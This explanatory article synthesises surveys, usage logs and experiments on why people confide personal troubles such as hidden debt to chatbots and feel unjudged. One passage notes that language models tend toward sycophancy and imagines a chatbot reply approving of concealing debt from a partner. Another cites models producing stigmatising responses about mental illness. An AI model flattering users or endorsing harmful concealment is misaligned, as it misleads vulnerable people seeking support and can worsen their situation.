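# Confiding in language models: how feeling unjudged affects the use of AI for emotional support

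## What does it mean to confide in a language model and feel unjudged?

Many people tell chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about troubles they keep from other people, and a common reason they give is that the chatbot does not judge them. The troubles are often ordinary. Suppose a man secretly owes £9,000 on two credit cards. He has twice started to tell his partner, but he is ashamed and stopped both times. One night he types the whole story into a chatbot, including the missed payments and his lie about where his bonus went. The reply treats the debt as a problem to sort out and contains no reproach. He feels relieved, although he still has not told his partner.

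### What produces the reply

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on a very large amount of writing, adjusting billions of numerical settings until it predicts the next fragment of text well. They then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, so that it continues a conversation the way a helpful assistant would. When the man presses send, the model computes how likely each possible next fragment is, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and this repeats until the reply is complete. With the well-known chatbots, this happens on a company's computers, so his phone sends his message there.

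The products built on such models differ in purpose. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, can be used for anything from tax questions to grief. A companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, offers an ongoing personal relationship, usually with a named character. A therapy chatbot is designed and tested to deliver a psychological treatment. Woebot, for example, used short daily conversations to offer cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on unhelpful thoughts and habits.

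Purohit and Heuer (2026) point out in *A Conditional Companion* that most mental health chatbots before language models followed scripts or decision trees. Scripts leave less room for error, but users found them repetitive. A general-purpose model composes each reply as it goes, which makes it more flexible but much harder to check in advance. A trial in which the scripted chatbot Woebot reduced depressive symptoms over two weeks is therefore weak evidence about ChatGPT's effects on its users.

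### Telling, hiding and looking good

Self-disclosure means telling another party personal facts, thoughts or feelings. Researchers measure it by asking people how much they shared, by having raters read what they said, or by analysing the text. These measures can disagree. For example, the man may sincerely report that he told the chatbot everything but have left out the online betting.

Fear of negative evaluation is worry that a particular listener will think badly of you, and psychologists usually measure it by questionnaire. It varies with the listener, so the man dreads his partner's opinion but hardly thinks about the bank's. Impression management is shaping what you say in order to look good. He could do this without lying by telling her that the cards are "a bit high this month." Researchers have long tested whether people do less of this when a computer asks the questions.

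Stigma is disapproval attached to a condition or act, and self-stigma is that disapproval turned on oneself. In *Disclosure is not destigmatization*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) add anticipated stigma, a person's expectation that others will judge, reject or devalue them, and consider it particularly relevant to whether people disclose. They write about mental illness, but the terms fit debt reasonably well. The man's contempt for himself is self-stigma, and his certainty that his partner would share it is anticipated stigma.

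Talking to a chatbot may leave both unchanged. Chen and colleagues argue that a person can tell a chatbot about depression and still hide it from family, employers and doctors. They describe such systems as stigma buffers, which spare people from encountering stigma but don't reduce it. They base this argument on existing studies, many of which measured willingness to disclose but not stigma. This is a good reason not to take the man's openness at midnight as a sign that he has become less ashamed.

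### Why people hide problems, and what hiding costs

Gulf Today's *Survey finds financial secrets as harmful as cheating* (2026) reports that 9% of Americans in committed relationships hide major debts, expenses or income from their partners. In Britain, 38% of people stay silent about money worries because they are embarrassed or expect others to judge them, according to MoneyHelper's *Are your loved ones keeping money secrets from you?* Hristina Nikolova of Boston College and her co-authors include expected judgement in their definition of "financial infidelity", which is doing something with money that you think your partner will disapprove of and then concealing it.

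People who expect to be judged are sometimes right. In *The New Psychology of Secrecy*, a review of the research, Slepian (2024) notes that confidants are more likely to pass on a secret if they find it morally objectionable, as a punishment. Confessing to the person concerned can also end a relationship. Other motives for confiding in a chatbot have little to do with judgement. One man whom Purohit and Heuer interviewed talked to a chatbot every day during his father's cancer treatment because he did not want to add his own worries to his father's. He was trying not to be a burden, which differs from avoiding blame, although people often describe the two together.

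Keeping secrets is normal. The average person has about 13, five of which they have told nobody, according to Young (2024) in *The psychology of secrets*. In the studies that Slepian reviews, people who think about a secret more often when nobody is asking about it tend to be harmed more. Thinking about it in this way brings shame, isolation and a sense of being inauthentic. People seldom have to conceal a secret actively, and doing so often adds no measurable harm. Secrecy also cuts people off from the help that others could give.

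It is less certain how much lasting harm a burdensome secret does. *How Much Is It Weighing on You?* (2023), which developed a questionnaire on the burden of secrets, found that people who felt strong pressure to reveal a secret were more anxious and depressed at the time. However, the pressure did not predict later changes in their anxiety or depression. Part of the link may exist because distress makes a secret feel more burdensome.

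Shame can do more concrete harm when it concerns debt. *Financial shame spirals* (Gladstone, Jachimowicz and colleagues, 2021) reports six studies with 9,110 participants in all. It separates shame, in which people condemn their whole self, from guilt, in which they condemn one act. Guilt tends to prompt apology and repair, while shame prompts people to withdraw. They stop checking balances and leave letters unopened, and the debt grows. In an experiment with 301 people, videos that induced shame increased withdrawal. The researchers also used bank records and long-running surveys, including comparisons between identical twins, to connect shame with later hardship. The surveys asked about shame in general, not shame about money, and no single experiment could track people from feeling ashamed to having a worse credit score years later. Still, the results from the different methods agree,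 which makes it plausible that avoiding a debt makes it worse.

Telling someone a secret usually helps. Slepian calls it confession when people reveal a secret to the person they were keeping it from, and confiding when they reveal it to a third party. Confiding tends to go better than people expect, and those who receive support feel more able to cope and dwell on the secret less. It can backfire in the rare case where the confidant reacts very badly. People look for confidants who are compassionate but also assertive enough to push them to act.

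The man with the credit cards has, in a sense, confided, but he has not confessed. Slepian's evidence, however, is about human confidants. A friend who has been told a secret knows about it afterward and may ask next week how it went. We need separate evidence to show that typing the same words to a chatbot brings the same relief.

### Three claims in one sentence

"It doesn't judge me" can mean that the user feels unjudged, that the system forms no judgement, or that the disclosure has no consequences. People shift between these meanings without noticing. Users are the best authority on whether they feel unjudged, but they can feel entirely safe and still be wrong about both the system and the consequences.

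There is good evidence that some users feel unjudged. Purohit and Heuer interviewed 20 people in the UK with diagnosed conditions such as depression, anxiety or PTSD who already used language models for support. Eleven of them described the chatbot as an outlet free of judgement. One had held things back from his therapist: "I knew I could, but I didn't feel like I could." Another found sexual anxiety too embarrassing to raise with a doctor but not with Microsoft's Copilot. One woman still sometimes hesitated to type something because it seemed stupid, and would remind herself that "it's just AI". The researchers recruited only people who used these tools, so the interviews show what the experience is like but not how common it is.

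The man who had held back from his therapist also said of ChatGPT, "I know it wouldn't judge me." This is a claim about the system, and he had no way of knowing whether it was true. Philosophers dispute whether a language model can hold an opinion of anyone, but models do produce judgements in the sense of evaluations. They grade essays and rank job applicants, and a lender could ask the same model that comforted the man to assess a borrower with his history. A model that replies gently to someone in one conversation could also describe the same kind of person harshly in another. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which language models generated stigmatising responses about people with mental illness, including borderline personality disorder and substance use disorders.

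Whether a disclosure has consequences depends on what happens to the words and on what the user does next. The company may keep the conversation, or the man's partner may pick up the phone and read it. He may follow bad advice, or feel so much better that he puts off ringing the card company for another month, at 25% interest. All of this can happen without anyone thinking less of him. Someone can also feel unjudged by a chatbot and still decline to give it a name. Purohit and Heuer found that their interviewees frequently took steps to protect their privacy.

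### Accepting a person and approving of what they do

The distinction between a bad self and a bad act, which separates shame from guilt, has a counterpart in the work of Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who developed client-centred therapy. He held that people open up and change when a therapist steadily accepts them whatever they say or feel, which he came to call unconditional positive regard. In a later passage, reproduced in *Client-Centered Therapy*, he describes it as a "positive, nonjudgmental, accepting attitude".

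Rogers (1946), in *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, wrote that acceptance "involves neither approval nor disapproval". The counsellor may set limits on behaviour but not on attitudes. A child may not break the window and an adult may not stay past the hour, but the counsellor fully accepts the wish to do either. Rogers expected that clients who felt understood and not evaluated would drop their defences, bring out feelings they had denied even to themselves, and then choose new goals on their own initiative. He made this prediction with great confidence, based on clinical records and some early case analyses, but the distinction between acceptance and approval does not depend on whether he was right.

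Suppose the chatbot had told the man that he had done nothing wrong by hiding the debt and that his partner would only have overreacted. That reply would approve of the concealment, which is a favourable judgement. In an accepting reply, the chatbot might say that he seems frightened of losing her respect and has been alone with this for a long time, and leave open whether hiding the debt was right. He could feel unjudged after either reply, so he can't tell from that feeling which kind he received. This matters because language models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

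Purohit and Heuer suggest that language models appear to offer unconditional positive regard. The resemblance is real for the user, but Rogers was describing an attitude that the therapist actually has, and he paired it with genuineness, the absence of a professional front. A model can generate accepting sentences whether or not it has any such attitude. In 1946, Rogers also told counsellors to refrain from persuasion, reassurance and advice, which he thought would get in the way. Yet these were much of what the interviewees liked, along with the freedom from judgement. One used ChatGPT for advice before he tried Google, and another called it "a good morale booster".

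The first program people are known to have confided in also drew on Rogers's method. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) described software he had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study conversation between people and machines. Its best-known script imitated a Rogerian therapist by finding a keyword and turning the user's sentence into a question, so that "I am very unhappy" could become "How long have you been very unhappy?" In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program and knew it was a machine, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. He took this as a sign of how well the program kept up an illusion of understanding. But this is a single anecdote, and she may simply have not wanted him to read what she wrote, whatever she thought of the program. According to Invention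 & Technology's *Joe and Eliza*, other users refused to let him record their sessions.

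## How many people take personal problems to chatbots, and who are they?

Ten percent of American adults say they use chatbots "for emotional support or advice", and 4% "for companionship", according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The report is based on a survey of 5,119 adults by Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, between 17 and 23 February 2026. Pew asked those who used chatbots, "Do you ever use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?" The percentages are of all adults, not only chatbot users.

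Ten percent of adults have turned to a chatbot for support or advice. Only 49% of adults use chatbots, so that is about one in five users (10/49).

The margin of error is 1.6 percentage points for all adults, but that doesn't account for people misreading a question. "Ever" includes people who tried it once and never went back. The man with the credit cards might answer no, because he thinks of that night as getting help with money. People who hide a problem from their families may also be reluctant to tell a pollster that they took it to a chatbot. Most of Pew's respondents answered online, with no interviewer listening, which probably makes them less reluctant.

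*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a much larger figure, 27%. Journalists at The Washington Post helped write the questionnaire, and the polling company YouGov surveyed American internet users between 18 and 22 May 2026. From a sample of 4,031, YouGov selected 1,000 people who had used language models for at least one of seven purposes in the past six months. These purposes included discussing feelings, seeking company when lonely and romantic chat, but also simple entertainment, so someone who had never confided in a chatbot could count as an "AI companion user".

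Entertainment was the most common of the seven purposes, at 66% of the group, while 38% asked for advice on personal matters and 32% discussed feelings or "things on my mind". Because the group made up 27% of internet-using adults, those last two shares equal about 10% and 9% of all internet-using adults. That is very close to Pew's result, so the two surveys differ much less than their headline figures do.

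In the Elon survey, reported in *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) also asked the selected group, "Do you ever tell AI things that you would NOT tell other people?" In this group, which made up 27% of internet-using adults, 39% said they had. That means about one internet-using adult in ten has told a chatbot something they would keep from other people. The true share could be higher, because nobody outside the group was asked. But the question also doesn't separate shameful secrets from things that would merely bore a friend. One respondent said they ramble for hours about random topics.

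Even in this group, not everyone feels unjudged. After talking to AI, 17% said they often or sometimes felt judged.

### Why the figures differ

Survey results differ partly because the questions are worded differently. Half of the Elon group agreed with the statement "I use AI to talk through personal problems or feelings", but only 32% of the same group, surveyed the same week, had picked discussing their feelings from the list of recent uses. Agreeing with a statement is easier than picking an item from a list, and the list covered only the past six months, while the statement had no time limit.

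In November, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reported on research by Dorit Hadar Shoval. The "users" in the title are people who already use generative AI, so anyone who took the figure as a third of the population would greatly overestimate how common the practice is.

Surveys from other countries often report higher figures. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, a May 2026 policy brief, collects several of them. About 37% of adults in the UK have used chatbots for mental health support, as have 28% of community members in an Australian study. In a survey on a Chinese social platform, nearly half of young respondents had discussed their mental health with a chatbot. In a survey of consumers in ten markets, the figure was 54%, but this was for "emotional or mental well-being purposes", a very broad category.

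These figures do not show that the British confide in chatbots nearly four times as often as Americans, because differences in survey methods can produce large gaps even within one country. The same brief gives a preliminary figure of 24% for US adults, more than double Pew's. "Mental health support" might also include looking up the side effects of an antidepressant, which involves no confiding. According to the brief, robust epidemiological data do not yet exist. Pew's figure is the better guide for the United States because its sample represents the whole adult population and its question is fairly narrow.

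### What conversation logs add

Chatbot companies can count conversations directly, without relying on users' memory or candour, and their figures are much lower. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, in which 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. The often-quoted figure of about 3% comes from a 2025 study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, which used an automated tool to analyse conversations without staff reading them. According to *Claude for Affective Use*, a summary of that study, 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations involved interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling or companionship. Romantic and sexual roleplay made up less than 0.1%.

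Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. A Claude model identified about 38,000 of these, or 6%, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives.

This does not mean that personal use doubled in a year. The 2026 definition includes decisions about careers, health and money, so "Should I take the job?" counts. Someone who describes an argument with her sister and asks for nothing might not count, even though she has confided more. The 6% is also not the share of users who ever ask for guidance. If someone asks for it in one conversation out of twenty, a randomly chosen conversation will usually be one of the other nineteen.

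A small share of conversations can involve many people. Suppose 100 people each have 50 conversations a month, and 20 of them each use five of those to discuss a personal problem. Then 100 of the 5,000 conversations, or 2%, are personal, but 20% of the people have had one. These invented numbers are close to OpenAI's 1.9% of messages and Pew's one user in five, so the logs and the surveys can both be right.

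The totals are also large. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* describes the same 2025 data. At over 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is more than 47 million. If each person sent ten of those, they would come from nearly five million people a day.

OpenAI regularly updates its usage data, and the October edition of its *Signals individual data* (2026) sorts messages up to September 2026 into asking, doing and expressing. A message counts as expressing only if the user shares views or feelings and wants neither information nor action, so this category can't be used to measure confiding. If the man with the credit cards types "How do I tell her?", his message counts as asking, as would a question about train times.

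The data also leave out users who give their age as under 18 and those who have opted out of letting OpenAI train on their conversations, according to the company's February report on its methods (OpenAI, 2026). People with sensitive things to say may be more likely to opt out, which would make personal use look rarer than it is.

Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that work-related messages on consumer accounts declined steadily between July 2024 and December 2025. This shift towards personal use is poor evidence that people are confiding more, because "personal" here means anything outside work, including recipes and holiday plans.

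### Who they are

Age makes a large difference. The table combines Pew Research Center's figures on chatbot use with the age breakdown in its *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. The last column divides the share who seek support by the share who use chatbots at all.

| Age | Use chatbots at all | Use them for companionship | Use them for emotional support or advice | Support-seekers as a share of chatbot users |
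|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 7% | 20% | about 30% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 6% | 13% | about 21% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 2% | 4% | about 10% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 1% | 2% | about 9% |

Adults under 30 are ten times as likely as those over 65 to seek support from a chatbot. Among people who already use chatbots, they are about three times as likely. Much of the age difference therefore exists because older people are less likely to use chatbots at all.

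Pew's February 2026 report on US teenagers found that 12% get emotional support or advice from chatbots, a smaller share than among young adults. *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice* (Gotkine, 2026) reports a study in which almost one in five adolescents used chatbots for mental health advice, though the wording of the questions again differs.

More men (30%) than women (24%) fell into Elon's broad category, while Pew found women slightly more likely to seek emotional support or advice. The results probably differ because Elon's category includes fun, and Pew found that men use chatbots for fun more than women do. Pew found no gender difference in use for companionship.

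In Shoval's *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, a study of 584 adults who used generative AI, distress was the strongest predictor of turning to AI for emotional support or coping advice. Overall, 29.3% had done so, compared with 47.0% of those in severe distress. The study used a standard questionnaire to measure depression, anxiety and stress. It measured everything at one point in time, so it can't establish whether distress led people to chatbots or whether using them added to the distress.

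The same study looked at attachment, meaning how people tend to relate to those close to them. People who worry about rejection used AI for support more often, but mostly because they were more distressed. People who avoid closeness used it less, even after adjusting for distress. This is a little surprising, because they would have used it more if chatbots mainly attracted people who find intimacy with humans uncomfortable.

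*The Relational Amplifier*, which also covers 584 adults and appears to use the same sample, found that distress alone did not explain who sought support. The people most likely to seek support were highly distressed, tended to see the AI as humanlike, and felt anxious about their relationship with it. A pattern that depends on three traits at once can easily arise by chance in a sample of this size, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

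Some people may confide in a chatbot largely because they already use one for other things. Fordham University describes a study of 675 American students, 18% of whom had used AI for mental health purposes. The rate was roughly double among those with moderate or severe depression, severe anxiety or suicidality. But one of the strongest predictors was using AI for tasks such as schoolwork or planning a trip.

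Most of them still have other people to talk to. In the Elon group, 59% said they would rather talk to friends or family than to AI, and 11% preferred AI. In Anthropic's 2026 analysis, 22% of those seeking guidance mentioned other sources of support they had tried, including relatives, professionals and websites. The other 78% may have had such support but not mentioned it.

### What they bring

Much of what people bring to chatbots is practical. Of the conversations that Anthropic classed as personal guidance, 27% concerned health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. The company also found high-stakes subjects, including credit card debt, medication doses and immigration. Some users said they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional, a motive unrelated to being judged.

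The written answers in the Elon survey are more intimate. People described telling a chatbot that they were bisexual, that they argued with a boyfriend about sex, or that they had done things they were "deeply ashamed of". One person wrote, "I can cry to it instead of bothering my husband", another example of the wish not to be a burden. A person with bipolar II disorder tells a chatbot, but not a therapist, about thoughts of suicide, for fear of being forced into hospital rather than of being judged. The Imagining the Digital Future Center chose these answers to illustrate themes, so they don't show how common each motive is.

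### What the public thinks of it

More Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for emotional support than think they help. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* reports a survey of 3,488 adults conducted between 22 and 28 June 2026. On loneliness, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt the people who use them for support, and 19% said they do more to help. The split was 36% to 17% for depression and 29% to 22% for stress. Around three in ten were unsure about each. Asian adults were more positive about loneliness, with 37% saying that chatbots help and 25% that they hurt.

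Most respondents do not use chatbots for support themselves, so these are opinions about other people. When Pew asked chatbot users in February about their own happiness, 74% said chatbots neither helped nor hurt it, 16% said they helped, and 9% said they hurt. That question covered every kind of use, so the answers don't show the effect of confiding in particular.

Adults under 30 are the most likely to seek support from chatbots and the most pessimistic about how chatbots affect loneliness. In this age group, 49% say chatbots hurt and 23% say they help. Those who say chatbots hurt could all be among the four in five who do not use them for support, so these figures do not show that young users distrust chatbots.

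## Why does a chatbot feel less judgemental than a person?

The best-tested explanation is that people think a chatbot has no feelings or motives of its own, so its opinion of them hardly matters. Other explanations concern the situation. A chatbot cannot gossip with the user's friends or get tired of listening, it lets people type at their own speed, and its replies are usually kind. All of this was true when the man with the credit cards typed out his story, so he could not have said which part put him at ease, but experiments can separate some of these factors.

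### A listener without feelings

Mind perception is how far people see another being or machine as able to think and feel. Psychologists usually divide it into agency (the capacity to think, plan and act) and experience (the capacity to sense and feel). People often regard AI as competent at analysis, but they see it as far less able to sense and feel than a human.

Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, argue that AI is a less threatening listener because people assume that a machine without feelings has no social motives, so they worry less about what it thinks of them. A friend who hears about someone's debt might be disappointed, or bring it up in an argument a year later. Raveendhran and Foulk therefore predicted that people would feel better after support from AI than after the same support from a human.

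They began by asking 199 employed American adults, in February 2025, whether humans and AI systems "have the capacity to" judge people negatively, disapprove of their behaviour and form bad impressions of them. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), the average was 6.20 for humans and 3.76 for AI.

That gap is very large, but 3.76 is close to the middle of the scale, so the average participant was nearly undecided about whether AI can judge people. Participants were much more doubtful that AI can empathise with them, rating it 2.69 on average, compared with 6.41 for humans.

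The question also leaves open whether people think AI is unable to judge or has no interest in doing so. Raveendhran and Foulk acknowledge that their studies cannot separate the two. Learning that a lender could use a chatbot to assess borrowers might make someone warier if they had believed it couldn't evaluate people, and might not affect someone who already believed it could but didn't care.

Older research also suggests that people see less of a mind in machines. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies that compared human partners with artificial ones that performed equally well, including robots and virtual humans. People thought the artificial partners were less capable of acting intentionally and less responsible for what happened. Yet on average they rated both kinds of partner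 about the same on qualities such as rapport and empathy.

### Changing only the label

For their first main experiment, in October 2021, Raveendhran and Foulk asked 600 employed American adults to imagine that they worked in a university bookshop and that a traffic jam had made them half an hour late. The participants listened to a recording of their supervisor being rude about it, then wrote down what had happened and how they felt. Half believed they were sending this to a coworker, and half to an AI system. After a short wait, everyone heard the same recorded reply.

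Participants then rated eight statements about fear of negative evaluation, such as being worried about the impression they had made, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). The average rating was 3.00 among those who thought the reply came from AI and 3.45 among those who thought it came from a coworker.

This difference was moderate (d = 0.44), a little under half of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores vary. If you picked one person at random from each group, the person from the AI-label group would be the less fearful of the two about 62% of the time, which leaves plenty of exceptions. Because everyone heard the same words in the same voice, the difference must come from what people believed about the source.

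People apparently feared being judged by a stranger they would never meet about as much as by a coworker they would have to face the next day. Raveendhran and Foulk tested this in a version of their experiment with 1,099 people, some of whom believed that the reply came from a stranger at a support hotline. Average fear was 2.80 for AI, 3.21 for the coworker and 3.12 for the stranger. The gap between the coworker and the stranger is small enough to be chance.

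The data for this second study date from January 2021, so both experiments took place more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Few participants can have had much experience of confiding in a machine that composes its own replies. They were reacting to their idea of an AI system, and people's idea of AI may have changed since.

### Live conversations

The third study, in July and August 2023, used real exchanges. Its 448 participants described a bad encounter from their own lives, such as a driver cutting them off or a disagreement with a coworker. Half sent the description to a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model. The rest sent it to another paid participant, whom the researchers had asked to be supportive. Each side could send only one message.

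Fear of negative evaluation was again lower with AI, at 1.39 compared with 1.74 with a human, and the effect was almost the same size as in the first experiment (d = 0.43). But 1 on this scale means "not at all", so most people had little fear of the human either, perhaps because they were writing to a stranger about something that was mostly someone else's fault.

In the two label experiments, the AI groups also reported less anxiety, stress and negative emotion, but in the live study there was no significant difference in any of these. Raveendhran and Foulk had not predicted one, because the quality of the replies now varied from person to person. They had predicted that AI would improve well-being indirectly, by reducing fear, and their analysis found this indirect effect.

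### Does less fear make people feel better?

Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate step. In the first experiment, the AI group's anxiety was 0.54 points lower. The analysis attributes 0.10 to 0.23 points of this difference, or roughly a fifth to two-fifths, to reduced fear of judgement. Even if the analysis is right, most of the difference came from something else.

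Fear of judgement may not be what links the label to anxiety. Raveendhran and Foulk assigned the label at random, so they can show that it changed both fear and anxiety. But they only measured fear, after the reply and along with anxiety, and found that the two went together. An anxious person may be quicker to suspect that a listener disapproves, in which case the anxiety produces the fear. Embarrassment at having bothered a coworker could also raise both.

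A stronger test would vary people's fear of judgement while keeping the listener the same. For example, researchers could have everyone talk to the same chatbot but tell half of them that it would rate their character afterwards. If that half felt worse than the others, fear of judgement would be the likely reason.

The live study is especially hard to interpret because its data fit two explanations. AI may have relieved people's fear but comforted them less in some other way, so that the two effects cancelled out, or lower fear may not have improved their mood.

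All six of the main studies concerned minor slights, and Raveendhran and Foulk say that their findings may not extend to serious problems. In most of these encounters, someone else had behaved badly. The man with the credit cards is ashamed of what he himself did, which gives a listener much more to judge. The difference between a chatbot and a person might be wider for him, but the experiments didn't test this. The researchers also measured everything immediately after a single exchange, so we don't know whether the feeling lasts until the next day or over repeated conversations.

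### Better than expected

The other three studies examined a second effect of the same belief. People who expect little empathy from AI may be pleasantly surprised by the support they get, and so think it works well. This better explains why a chatbot seems helpful than why it seems non-judgemental, though users may not separate the two.

In November 2024, 499 people talked about a negative encounter with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers told half of them that they were talking to a trained person at a support hotline, and the other half that they were talking to an AI. Everyone then rated the listener's empathy from 0 to 100, where 50 meant as much as they had expected. The average rating was 71.92 among people who were told the listener was an AI and 65.49 among those who were told it was a person.

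A smaller study of 294 participants used the same deception and had similar results, with averages of 59.27 and 50.13. Those who knew they were talking to AI also thought the support was more effective and felt freer to express negative emotions. Unlike the other five studies, this one was not preregistered, meaning the researchers had not publicly committed to their predictions and methods beforehand.

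Before the conversations in the larger study, participants rated AI's capacity for empathy at 2.77 out of 7 and humans' at 6.18. With expectations that low, the AI could exceed them by more than a human would and still seem less empathetic. Some participants may also have guessed that the "hotline worker" was a machine and rated it lower for that reason. The researchers did not ask about this because the question might have made participants suspicious.

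In the final study, 401 participants received support from either real human helpers or the chatbot. The two groups did not differ significantly in how effective they thought the support was. The indirect effect through exceeded expectations was only just distinguishable from zero, with a confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.31.

In all four studies with real conversations, the researchers also counted words expressing negative emotion, anxiety, anger and sadness. People used these words about equally often whether they thought they were writing to AI or to a human. This suggests that feeling less afraid did not lead people to use more distressed language, though a word count cannot show what someone leaves out.

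The two effects may not last together. People fear a chatbot's judgement less because they think it has no feelings, and they are impressed when it seems to have some. Over time, they may come to expect warm replies, and a chatbot that seems to care might also seem able to disapprove. Raveendhran and Foulk warn that making AI too humanlike could backfire in this way, but they did not test this.

### Nobody for it to tell

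People also fear that a listener will repeat what they say. *Avoiding Social Judgment, Seeking Privacy* (Sharmin and Afrin, 2026) surveyed 109 mothers and pregnant women, mostly from South Asian backgrounds, about Facebook parenting groups. Relatives and neighbours often belong to the same groups. One mother who sometimes shouts at her children wanted advice but would not ask there because she thought people would see her as a "horrible mother". Another wrote, "Known persons will know my problem and judge me later," and added that strangers would be entertained by it.

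In this survey, 41.3% said they avoid asking questions in such groups for fear of "mom-shaming" and prefer language models, and another 22.9% said "maybe". The share who said yes was 28% among women in nuclear families (19 of 67) and 62% among the rest (26 of 42), most of whom lived in joint families, where several generations often share a home. This fits the idea that people value a private listener more when relatives are watching. But the researchers combined the avoidance, the reason for it and the preference for AI in a single question, which encourages people to agree with all three. They also recruited mainly through Facebook groups, so the figures are weak evidence about mothers in general.

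Facebook allows anonymous posts, but the women did not think this solved the problem. A group's administrators can still see who wrote a post. One woman was also afraid of cruelty, and said that negative comments could "easily break" her even if nobody knew who she was.

For *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, Ramirez, Barnas and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans aged 14 to 18 who had hurt themselves in the past month. Nearly all said that self-injury carries a stigma, and many feared being judged or misunderstood. Several also worried that a therapist would have to tell their parents. One was terrified of telling anyone because whoever she told would "have to tell other people", which can happen even when the adult is sympathetic.

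ChatGPT seems to have nobody to tell, although other people may be able to see the conversation. One teenager said, "It's almost easier to open up to, because you know it's not human."

The hotline experiment suggests that gossip is only part of the explanation. People feared a hotline worker's judgement about as much as a coworker's, even though the hotline worker does not know their colleagues and has little opportunity to gossip with them. However, the participants were only imagining these listeners and anyone the coworker might have told. A mother whose sister-in-law reads the Facebook group has more reason to worry about gossip than they did.

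### Not being a burden

Some people expect sympathy from others but still don't confide in them, because they don't want to be a burden. A woman interviewed by Purohit and Heuer said, "I've got friends, but I don't want to lean on them." She was desperate, so she asked ChatGPT. A teenager told Ramirez and colleagues, "You can rant guilt free to a bot because you're not being annoying." *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026), a study of Reddit posts, also found that people turned to language models partly to avoid burdening anyone.

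Worrying about annoying a friend overlaps with fear of judgement, since a friend who finds you annoying thinks a little less of you. But a man with credit card debt could be certain that his oldest friend would be kind about it and still not ring him at one in the morning, for fear of being a nuisance.

Zhou and colleagues found that people behave less generously towards artificial partners than towards human ones and are less morally engaged with them, which includes feeling less guilt. That may be why the teenager could rant without guilt. This is a guess, because Raveendhran and Foulk did not measure whether their participants felt like a burden, and interviews cannot show how much that feeling contributes.

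Several of the teenagers were self-conscious about using a chatbot, and one began, "This is really dumb, but I don't care, I guess." They may have avoided judgement for what they confided but still expected to be judged for confiding in a chatbot.

### Typing at one's own pace

One of Purohit and Heuer's interviewees found typing easier than speaking, because he might not know the exact words when he spoke. In a chat window, he could "get into a flow and just keep going". Another liked being able to keep a subject out of the conversation. Users can also hesitate or delete a sentence without anyone seeing.

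This control has drawbacks. A therapist who notices a client avoiding something can return to it at a better moment, which one interviewee said ChatGPT can't do. Purohit and Heuer call the sense of control an illusion, since someone in distress may steer the conversation away from what would help. Having time to rewrite a message also lets people manage the impression they make. The man could change "I lied to her about my bonus" to "I haven't been completely open with her" before sending it.

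Typing can't explain all of the difference between chatbots and people. Everyone in the 2023 live study typed, and they still feared judgement more from a human than from a chatbot. Typing may help explain why a chatbot feels easier than a therapist's office, but if so, texting a friend should feel easier too.

### A kind reply

The people whose ratings help train a language model probably prefer considerate answers to curt ones, so the model learns to be considerate. Many users notice this. One man told Purohit and Heuer that his therapist had been a "cold fish" who never seemed to smile, while ChatGPT was friendly.

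Both groups in the first label experiment heard the same reply, so the effect doesn't require a kinder one. Kinder replies could still add to the effect, and in the live study the chatbot may have written kinder messages than the paid strangers did. None of Raveendhran and Foulk's experiments compared a warm chatbot with a cold one, so they can't show how much feeling unjudged depends on the chatbot's training.

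Only a minority of mothers in one survey valued language models for their warmth. *Beyond Judgment* (Sharmin and Ratna, 2026) asked 107 women, apparently mostly the same ones as in the Facebook study, to choose between four views. More than half (57%) still missed human warmth and saw the model mainly as a tool. A fifth (20.6%) found its tone surprisingly empathetic, 12.1% valued its accuracy most, and 10.3% said the lack of human judgement mattered more than any concern about warmth.

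In answer to another question, about 80% of the women said they had at least occasionally preferred a language model because it did not judge or criticise them, but only about 20% did so often or always.

Two of their written answers show how ordinary the fear of being judged can be. One mother asked ChatGPT about meals for her underweight child because other people blamed her whenever she raised the subject. Another, whose baby had fallen, searched Google for what to check because she was afraid that people would judge her. Google could not comfort her, but it let her keep her question from the people she was worried about, which was apparently enough for her.

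### When a chatbot seems more judgemental

*Judgmental Bot* (Raimi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in four experiments on chatbots that screen people for mental health problems. Participants consistently thought a chatbot more judgemental than a human professional, although the conversations were identical. Those who saw the chatbot as judgemental were less willing to use the service, disclose information to it or follow its recommendations.

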